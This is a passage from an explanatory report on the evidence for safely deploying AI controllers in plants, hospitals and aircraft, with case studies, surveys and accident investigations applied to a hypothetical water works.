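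- The transfer is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
- Conventional rules are ready to take over.
- Staff can override the AI at any time.

Five of Google's eight controls concern detecting a problem or taking over from the AI. Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than would have saved the most energy.

Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. Other changes at the data centres since the baseline period could have contributed. Gamble and Gao do not say how often the automatic transfer occurred or staff stepped in. Their account is therefore evidence of which controls Google thought necessary, but much weaker evidence that those controls worked.

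*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later project with a better comparison. The researchers tested a similar AI at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. The AI and the conventional controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site, and the researchers then compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the temperature and equipment limits about as often as the conventional controller. Its advantage was smallest in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment was close to capacity.

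The researchers, who worked for DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, were unusually open about maintenance. They had to write 83 limits for the AI. Some combinations of limits left it no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that both the AI and the conventional controller broke them. Readings from temperature sensors drifted, then jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors. Early versions of the model did not account for the AI's actions when predicting energy use, because the conventional controller had rarely varied its settings and the records contained few examples of other settings. An ordinary accuracy score did not reveal this flaw, so the team wrote tests to check that predictions responded correctly when a setting changed.

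They also retrained the model every day, so each of the roughly 45 days of AI control, alternating over three months, used a new version. The trial is good evidence about the method of training and checking, but no single version had a service record of more than a day. A water works that required six weeks of parallel running before each update could not deploy a new version every day. Daily updates were workable in the buildings because their own control systems checked every command and a mistake would usually have left a room too warm.

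### A chemical plant in Japan

Chemical plants are more like the water works. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, reported that its reinforcement-learning AI had run a distillation column for 35 days at a plant then owned by JSR. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Staff had previously set two valves by hand because conventional automation couldn't handle the effects of rain, snow and sudden temperature changes.

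Yokogawa extended the AI's authority in steps. The AI first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design. Engineers then checked its behaviour against past data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live readings. At this stage staff typed the AI's valve settings into the control system. The AI moved the valves directly only after this stage. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and had a planned response to an AI malfunction.

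The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control and that "no problems were observed". It did not define what counted as a problem, and a year without dangerous errors is compatible with an underlying rate of almost three a year.

Two company accounts appear to differ on whether the model was replaced after a plant shutdown. According to the 2023 announcement, one benefit was that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later customer story, says that a new version with "even higher stability" began operating after the shutdown in April 2022. Both may be true if the old model still worked and the new one worked better, but an operator budgeting for retests would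 want to know which model produced the year of results.

The customer story also reports that staff telephoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Nothing went wrong, but people who ask permission to stop a system may ask too late. The plant's staff say they can simply return to normal operation if the AI fails. Normal automation never managed these two valves, so someone would have to set them by hand again, and staff now get less practice at this because the AI does it.

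None of the accounts mentions whether the interlocks ever had to act. If they did not, the trial is no evidence that they work. The same problem applies to the analyser trip at the water works, which is needed about once in 20 years on average. There is a 61% chance that it will not be needed in a given ten years, and a trip that had never worked would then have no recorded failures.

### Newer projects in gas, heating and water

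Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation in October, at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several AI agents jointly control the unit that removes acid gases. The companies introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Initial results were 10% to 15% lower use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases), about 5% lower power use, and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and Yokogawa does not say how long the agents had been running.

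In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, university researchers Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) reported a less favourable result for an AI that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The AI chose every three minutes which boiler, generators and heat store to use. If the temperature in a storage tank left its permitted range, the conventional rules took over until the temperature was back within it.

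| Measure | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In 90 simulated days, the AI was 18% cheaper than the rule-based controller and kept the heat supply slightly closer to its target. In the real factory, it cost more and missed the target by three times as much, although engineers had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the site. The exact gap is uncertain because the real test lasted only three days per controller and the two runs started from different conditions. The result is still a strong reason not to treat simulated savings as a forecast.

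Many of the water industry's figures are forecasts. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a 2026 product that can adjust chemical doses, pumps and air blowers every few minutes, with staff able to take over at any time. RLCore's chief executive quoted simulated savings of 15% or 20% on a new customer's power bill and expected real data within two months. The wastewater disinfection project that Water Online reported will take 24 months. Its model will first run in parallel with the existing controls, then control the dosing automatically while staff supervise. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Controls automating clean water* reports measured improvements of 8% to 12% in energy efficiency and waste on a desalination system, but at pilot scale.

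AI that only advises has been in service longer. According to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, staff at one plant follow its recommendations nearly 100% of the time, and the plant has always complied with its permit. A plant in Wilmington, Delaware, is on course to save about $250,000 a year on disinfectant, or 20%. It used to add extra disinfectant because laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days. The savings are plausible, but the acceptance rate is ambiguous, since staff who had stopped checking the recommendations would also follow nearly all of them.

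Learned controllers are still unusual in plants. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a proposal for deciding when such a controller is ready for use, attributes this to the lack of a way to certify them. The published successes may therefore come from especially suitable sites, with good sensors, enthusiastic staff and a process that tolerates small mistakes, and companies had little reason to publicise failed trials.

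### A guard on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has perhaps the clearest service record of any runtime guard. It predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data and the aircraft's known performance, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. The system does not use machine learning.

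The US Air Force began installing the system widely in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The manufacturer Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated. One of the pilots saved was a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed turn and regained it as the aircraft was recovering.

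A save is easier to verify than most successes of a safety control, because flight data record the aircraft diving at the ground and the pilot not responding. Plants could collect similar evidence. For example, the water works could calculate how much chlorine would have reached customers from each dose that its hard limit blocks.

F-16s previously had only a warning. A former pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that it usually came late and that it gave nuisance alarms and false calls to "pull up". A warning also cannot help an unconscious pilot. Automatic action has an advantage here because it does not depend on the person whose failure created the danger.

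*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing needless activations above recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that took over the controls during a normal manoeuvre. Auto GCAS therefore activates only at the last moment when it can still avoid the ground. Staff will likewise find a way to bypass a chlorine limit that stops the pump every week for no reason. But a plant usually can't wait until the last moment, because its measurements arrive late.

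The guard itself has also needed maintenance. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes since 2010 to the predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude margins. These were meant to protect pilots in more situations and reduce needless activations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that the squadron that tested the system before it entered service continued to test fixes for problems found in the field.

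In December 2020 an F-16 pilot became disoriented at night over Michigan and died in the crash. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that the aircraft did not have the collision-avoidance system, although some other F-16s did. It had a warning function that measured height with a radar under the fuselage. In a steep dive or roll the radar no longer pointed at the ground, so the pilot got no warning. An AI trip that failed only during floods would likewise be unavailable in the conditions that made it necessary.

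In May 2023 an F-16 in South Korea did have Auto GCAS. About 11 seconds after take-off, in cloud, a partial power loss disrupted the navigation unit. The pilot's main display then showed a false horizon with no failure message, and he became disoriented. Auto GCAS relied on the same navigation unit, so it could not act. The pilot ejected with minor injuries. The same fault had created the danger and disabled the safeguard against it, which is why the water works needs a second analyser.

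The second *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* from the U.S. Air Force, on the loss in South Korea, also describes the maintenance history. Auto GCAS had failed on the same aircraft nine days before the accident. Technicians replaced the navigation unit's batteries and the unit passed its check, but the same fault message appeared again on the accident flight. The board could not determine what caused the power loss and found no evidence that the earlier repair was relevant. Even so, plant operators who find that a trip has failed should be slow to close the job just because a new part passes a test, since the trip may work that day while the cause of the fault remains.

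These records do not provide a probability of failure on demand. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, but that figure describes what the system is capable of. Calculating a failure rate from service would require a count of every occasion on which the system should have acted, including those when it was switched off or broken.

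### A sepsis warning in hospitals

Unlike most plants, hospitals have outsiders with access to their data. The best-known case is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It comes from Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone independent had published a large test of it.

In a 2021 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported testing the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%. About seven in eight alerts were false. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in most of the cases it caught, and treatment was late in only 183.

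The researchers also calculated the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.63 at Michigan, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. One hospital system cannot represent all hospitals, but the gap was large enough that no hospital could rely on the vendor's figure for its own patients.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, the news site STAT reported that October. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The antibiotics change matters most for other industries. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that uses the order as an input can score well by repeating that suspicion.

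Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured this effect in *NEJM AI* in 2024. When they counted only predictions made before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis, the score fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. Their data came from before the overhaul, so the result does not apply directly to the new version. Since each hospital may now train its own copy, no single test can show how well that version works.

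When testing an early-warning model, an operator should count only the warnings that came before staff did anything unusual. For example, if control-room staff at a water works take extra samples when they suspect pollution, and the model uses the number of samples as an input, it will appear to predict pollution when it may only be detecting the staff's response.

### Recalls and missing reports

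The FDA publishes recalls of medical devices, so hospitals can see faults across manufacturers. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function.

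About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That share is high partly because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, but it still supports closer monitoring in the first year. Recalls were also concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. The FDA authorises most AI devices because they are similar to an existing product, a route that often requires no trial on patients. Companies that skip trials may differ in other ways, so the pattern does not prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls.

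A recall can be a software correction that hospitals install while they continue to use the device, rather than a withdrawal. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, which might mean worse products, more customers to notice faults, or better systems for reporting them. The 6.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many devices have dangerous faults, partly because a manufacturer that never looks for faults will have no recalls.

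The FDA's database of adverse events has larger gaps. Boris Babic and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, searched it for 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports, nearly all of them about a handful of products. Most of the devices had no reported harm or malfunction. This is hardly proof that they are safe, because the reporting system is much better suited to a broken part than to a gradual loss of accuracy. If software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist also misses it, the patient may learn of the cancer two years later at another hospital, where nobody knows that AI was involved.

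Water treatment plants have the same problem with errors that leave no visible trace. Control-room staff will report a pump that stops, but they are less likely to report a chlorine dose that was slightly too low for a month, especially if the few customers who had stomach upsets never saw a doctor. The plant therefore has to keep comparing measured chlorine with the model's forecast even when nobody has complained.

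### Losing manual skill

The Japanese plant's fallback depends on people who can still set the valves by hand. The most direct evidence on whether AI weakens such skills comes from Poland. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four centres that began using AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

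Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's highlights and searched less carefully without them.

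A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same months, such as a change in workload. The study includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, including 734 with AI. If those numbers reflect how busy the doctors were, the doctors may have been more tired or hurried in the second period. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

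Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before the centres introduced it. In most randomised trials, this kind of AI raises detection, so the lower rate suggests that something besides lost skill had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. But the difference could easily be chance, and doctors who search less carefully might do so with AI as well. A convincing replication would follow doctors at similar centres without AI over the same months, to see whether their detection rate fell too.

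Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations, so the doctors may still have known how to search but paid less attention. In that case, a reminder or a week without AI might restore their performance, whereas doctors who had forgotten how to search would need retraining. The study can't show which happened.

Aviation researchers have studied the problem for longer, with automation that does not learn. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who had kept mentally following the flight while the automation flew retained these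 skills better.

Sixteen pilots are a small sample, but the distinction is useful for a control room. A monthly day on conventional dosing keeps staff familiar with the controls, but does little to maintain their ability to recognise a faulty sensor or choose a dose for unusual water, because most such days will be uneventful. The works could also have staff practise on recorded floods and sensor faults, with each person giving a diagnosis and a dose before seeing the model's answer.

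The works should start these tests before it installs the model, so that it has a baseline for measuring any decline. It should also test staff at a site that will not get the model, because the Polish study lacked such a comparison group. Detecting a fall of six percentage points in that study took more than 1,400 examinations, and one works would see far fewer difficult doses than that in a year. Recorded cases can make up the shortfall. They also reveal a loss of skill that daily operation would hide, because the model makes the decisions and the plant's results look normal until someone has to switch the model off.

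## Surveys and audits of operators

Audits and surveys cover many more organisations than service records do, including some with unimpressive practices. Auditors can read an organisation's documents, but surveys mostly record what one person at each organisation believes.

### The federal audit

The 2023 executive order on AI gave federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks in their infrastructure sectors. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for elections. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared them with six steps drawn from federal guidance. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), none of the 17 assessments completed all six steps.

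| Step | Result for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 complete, 2 partial |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 complete |
| Identify potential risks, with their likelihood and impact | 16 partial, 1 missing |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | None complete |
| Identify mitigations | 16 complete, 1 missing |
| Match mitigations to risks | 7 partial, 10 missing |

The agencies did worst on the steps that help set priorities. Only one assessment covered the likelihood of risks, and none had a measure that combined likelihood with impact. Nearly all listed mitigations, such as testing, backup systems and kill switches, but often didn't link them to particular risks. One discussed the risks of using AI to manage networks and mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable, but did not name any.

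GAO attributes the poor matching of controls to risks partly to the missing risk levels. They can't fully explain it, because an engineer can see that an analyser trip protects against an overdose without knowing how likely the overdose is. The agencies also blamed the 90-day deadline and the shortage of data on AI in their sectors. Most had followed a DHS template that did not ask for likelihood, risk levels or matching, so the gaps may be due more to the template than to the agencies' abilities.

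The audit did not examine operators' own risk assessments. It checked only whether each element was present, so an agency that invented a likelihood could have passed. GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a threat can exploit a vulnerability, which suits cyber attacks better than a river model that becomes less accurate when the river changes.

In August 2024, DHS issued a better template and asked agencies to match mitigations to uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings, but the template still did not fully cover likelihood. Matching mitigations to uses is also less precise than matching them to risks. At the water works, for example, stopping the pump would count as a mitigation for the dosing model, although it prevents overdosing and can cause underdosing.

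DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to close the remaining gaps quickly, but the recommendation was still open in February 2026. GAO reports that DHS had paused work under a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure while the government reviewed its policy. At that point, the estimated completion date was 31 March 2027, more than two years after the audit, so operators who want a complete method should not wait for DHS's.

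Operators can use the six steps to check their own registers. The water works' register, for example, gives a likelihood and a severity for each of four events but lists no controls, so it would fail the last two steps. Adding a column for controls would take an afternoon and would show that the works has three layers of control against an overdose but none yet for the regulator's audit trail.

### Could the plant run by hand?

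The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, surveyed 696 industrial security professionals in 2026. It asked whether their critical operations could continue safely for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without the central control system. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that 15% said their operations were fully capable of this, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know.

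The survey was about cyber incidents, which had affected 34% of respondents' organisations in the previous year. Operators can usually cope with switching off a faulty AI more easily than with losing the central control system, because the screens and conventional controllers still work. The 15% figure therefore probably understates how many plants could manage without their AI. It is a closer guide for a plant like the Japanese one, where the AI took over valves that no conventional automation had managed. An attacker could also disable the AI and the conventional controls together.

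Handling either kind of failure requires people who know the process, instructions that still work and enough staff for every shift. Suppose manual operation needs two extra people on each 12-hour shift. Running manually for 48 hours would take eight extra person-shifts, which a plant could cover with overtime. If engineers needed six weeks to repair and retest the model, manual operation would take 168 extra person-shifts, or the full-time work of eight people.

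*Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 31% of ransomware incidents in the survey stopped a facility or system for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. A plant that can run by hand for only two days would not be able to keep operating through any of these interruptions.

### Leaders and practitioners

SANS separately surveyed senior security executives, asking what would happen if an intruder fully compromised their company's office IT. Every leader who answered expected production to continue, 38% of them indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls. SANS concluded that leaders were more optimistic than the people they lead.

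The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two groups answered different questions. Leaders considered an attack on office IT, which might not affect the plant's control systems, while practitioners considered running without central control. Even the leaders who expected to use manual controls said they would do so only "temporarily", so a plant that could run by hand for 12 hours would fit both a confident leader's answer and a practitioner's "no".

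The leadership sample was also smaller, but SANS does not report its size. Thirteen leaders split five to eight would give the same percentages. Even if 13 randomly chosen leaders all expected production to continue, up to a fifth of all leaders could expect a halt, at 95% confidence.

Still, there are good reasons to expect leaders to be too confident. Self-report bias occurs when people's answers differ from the facts because they misremember, want to look competent or have never checked. A security executive responsible for the recovery plan may know it only as a document. Staff who have tried to carry out its steps, such as opening a stiff valve at night, know more about whether it works.

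Zorz describes the 696 respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton calls them industrial security professionals, many of whom may never have operated plant equipment. Some of the 40% who answered "don't know" may work at plants where the control-room staff do know. The result is therefore weak evidence that staff at 40% of plants don't know whether they could run the plant by hand.

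Selection bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Readers of a security trainer's surveys may work for companies that take security more seriously than most, which would make the results too favourable. Or they may answer because they have just had an incident, which would make the results too bleak. If the 696 respondents had been chosen at random, the 15% figure would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That margin does not account for either bias, and surveying more people of the same kind would not remove them.

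Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, 56% of SANS respondents reported a documented plan, which they had practised, for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The 2026 question was stricter, so its figure of 15% does not mean that capability collapsed in three years. For example, a plan to run one pump at half speed for an hour would count in 2023 but not in 2026.

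An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the answers. The water works could ask its safety manager, a shift leader and a night-shift employee each to write down, without conferring, how long the plant could run without the model and how long it could run without the conventional controller. It could then test each case in a supervised exercise. If the manager wrote "indefinitely" but the night shift needed help after four hours in the exercise, the works would know what to fix.

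### Few plans get a test

Only 29% of SANS respondents said their organisations tested their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% had never formally tested them. Among leaders, 14% reported routine technical checks such as searching the control systems for intruders. Leaders said 83% of their discussion-based exercises required the office IT security team to attend, but only 58% required plant managers and frontline staff. Participants in many exercises could therefore decide to "go to manual" when none of them had ever done so.

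Among organisations that tested every year and fully included their control systems in recovery planning, 46% expected to restore their most important facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Only 16% of respondents had fully included control systems in their planning, so the 46% is based on at most about 110 people. Companies that test may also have more money and newer equipment, which could explain some of the difference.

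These figures are forecasts too. Hinton cites a finding by Cohesity, a data-security company, that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. Testing could raise confidence without improving recovery, or it could improve recovery but make people less optimistic by showing them what goes wrong. Researchers would need to compare the forecasts with measured recovery times at the same sites to tell which is happening.

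### Veteran staff and single vendors

In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Only 5% reported no such dependence. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a third were deploying AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages. The most common investment was in detecting threats and anomalies, so most of this AI probably doesn't control equipment.

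Even so, using AI to make up for missing staff can weaken the fallback. If the water works lets an experienced employee retire because the model now chooses the dose, it loses the person who would have chosen it when the model failed. The loss is worse if the remaining staff also get out of practice, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have done. Before cutting a post, the works should have the remaining staff run the plant on recorded floods without help from the model or that employee.

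Staff also detect incidents. People spotted 20% of those that SANS respondents reported, while dedicated monitoring systems for operational technology found 38%. A plant that removes staff from a shift should count the incidents they used to catch, or it will credit the AI with the savings and overlook the lost detection.

Dependence on vendors is just as severe. SANS asked what would happen if an organisation's main automation vendor disappeared overnight, perhaps through bankruptcy, sanctions or a catastrophic breach. The results were:

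| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How long could you operate? | Indefinitely, 10%; would shut down or be unable to operate within a year, 58%; don't know, 13% |
| How long would switching vendors take? | One to three years, 42%; three to five years, 28%; impossible without rebuilding, 6% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them would have to stop before they finished switching. The question concerned whole automation systems, which are harder to replace than a dosing model. But an AI vendor can disappear more easily than a large maker of control systems, and a model that runs on the vendor's computers may stop working the same day. The works can prepare by keeping conventional dosing in working order and securing a contractual right to a local copy of the model.

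### Surveys with something to sell

Seven security vendors sponsored the SANS survey, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. One sponsor, Claroty, published its own survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders a month earlier. In a press release, Claroty (2026) reported that 58% had suffered an attack affecting their operations in the previous year, compared with 34% in the SANS survey. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so both figures could be right, but Claroty benefits from a high figure because it sells protection against such attacks.

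Hinton also cites a survey by Honeywell, which sells automation and security products. Among organisations that had an incident, 42% of those with a better view of their equipment were down for six hours or less, compared with 25% of the others. Buying Honeywell's products or having more engineers might explain the difference, and the survey cannot separate their effects.

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, a trade group, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the cybersecurity community. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, some of them meant to help plants adopt AI-based cyber defences. Roundtables can find problems that a questionnaire would miss, but they cannot show how common those problems are, and people who sell defences have an interest in which problems are raised.

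An operator can still use such surveys as a source of questions, such as what it would do after an incident. It needs an answer to that whether the true rate of incidents is 34% or 58%.

### Who checks hospital models

American hospitals have better survey data than most plants because the American Hospital Association asks hospitals across the country the same questions each year. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. About 65% used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients might deteriorate. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, which occurs when a model makes more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. MedTech Dive specifies that these two percentages cover only the hospitals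 that used models.

A version of the bias problem can arise at a water works. A dosing model could be accurate on average but inaccurate during floods, or for the part of town at the end of the longest pipe, and checking only the average would miss both problems.

Newer federal figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias. Including hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models raises the figures to 82% and 74%. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias. At most about 5% said they had checked none.

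The averages hide a large difference between independent hospitals and those in a group. The table gives the share that checked all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring after installation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a group | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% | 62% |

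The accuracy gap grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year. Hospital size mattered much less, with 65% of small hospitals and 74% of large ones checking accuracy in 2024. Small hospitals may be able to manage the work if a larger organisation supports them.

The question's wording may explain part of the gap, because it asked about evaluation with data "from your hospital or health system". A hospital in a group could say yes if engineers had tested the model only at another hospital in the group, whereas an independent hospital needed a test on its own data. Water companies should be equally careful about relying on a test from another of their works, where the river may be different.

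The survey shares a weakness with the SANS leadership survey, because the person who answers is typically the chief information officer. It also doesn't show how thorough the checks were. About half of hospitals responded in 2024, and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that those that did not were more often small, rural and independent. Both research teams gave more weight to answers from the kinds of hospital that seldom respond. This corrects for size and location, but not for the possibility that hospitals that check their models are keener to respond. If non-responding hospitals were half as likely to check their models as similar hospitals that responded, the true figure for accuracy checks would be about 54% instead of 71%.

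Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large rise in one year may partly reflect who filled in the form, but it resembles the British finding that many firms don't know what technology is inside their camera systems. Operators that don't know who developed a model can't ask the developer about updates.

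Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. The smallest, most remote hospitals were less likely than otherwise similar ones to use predictive AI but about equally likely to use generative AI. These hospitals had reported fewer checks on their predictive models, and generated text is harder to score than a prediction of who will fall ill.

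### What upkeep costs a small operator

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip local checks for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial reward, and a belief that nobody requires the checks. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models, as were those that had built their own, even though hospitals that buy a finished product know less about it.

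A commercial survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research gives a rough estimate of hospital spending on AI governance and safety. The median hospital allocated 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety to this work (Advisory Board, 2025). The median was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. Small hospitals also have smaller budgets, so the difference in money is greater than these percentages suggest.

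Much of the cost of upkeep does not depend on the number of people served. Suppose the water works' tests, drills and reviews take 60 working days a year at £400 a day, or £24,000. That is £1.20 per person for a works that supplies 20,000 people, but just over a penny for one that supplies 2 million. Small works could share an engineer, a set of seeded cases and the work of questioning the vendor, which is roughly what a hospital gets from belonging to a group. Each would still have to test its own sensors and practise with its own staff.

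Interviews can show how the work gets done, while a questionnaire records only that it gets done. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that interviews at academic medical centres found "well-defined", "emerging" and "interpersonal" approaches to evaluating AI, all shaped by local resources and infrastructure. These are among the best-equipped hospitals in the country, so informal arrangements are probably more common elsewhere. An arrangement that depends on one enthusiastic engineer can work well for years, and a survey would record it as a yes. The works should ask who would run next month's tests if that engineer left.

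A works that can't pay for the whole schedule can limit what the AI can do. If a separate mechanism keeps the dose within 10% of the conventional one, the model's worst recommendation does little harm and the works can test the model less often. The works then spends its money first on testing that mechanism and the conventional controller, which it would need even without the AI.

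## Accident investigations and repeated recalls

Accident investigators can find out whether a plant's emergency trip was able to work when it was needed, because they can dismantle the equipment, read the logs and question the staff. A survey might record only that the plant has a trip and tests it every year.

### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London. According to *Buncefield*, the official report by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's safety and environmental regulators, the tank's gauge stuck at 03:05, so the control-room screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The tank's three high-level alarms all relied on that gauge, and none sounded. An independent high-level switch, meant to close the pipeline valves, also failed. Petrol began to overflow by 05:37, and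 the vapour exploded just after 06:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that burned for five days. Nobody died, and the report notes that the harm could have been worse if the explosion had not happened early on a Sunday.

The switch was less than 18 months old and was tested periodically. It had a test lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold in the working position after each test. The manufacturer didn't explain this to the contractor that installed the switch. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off. After a test, the lever could therefore stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch.

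Passed proof tests were therefore no evidence of protection. So after the fictional water works tests the analyser trip, it should record the position of every lever, valve and cable, and have a second person check them.

The gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, a rate of about 50 times a year. By comparison, analysts may assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously once in 11 years. Not every stuck reading was dangerous, since supervisors often noticed and freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle. But they didn't enter these failures in the electronic defect log, the contractor never established the cause, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

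The supervisors' screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and that night the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The supervisors did not know that the flow in one pipeline had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour. The screen also had a red emergency stop button that several of them thought worked, but nobody had ever connected it.

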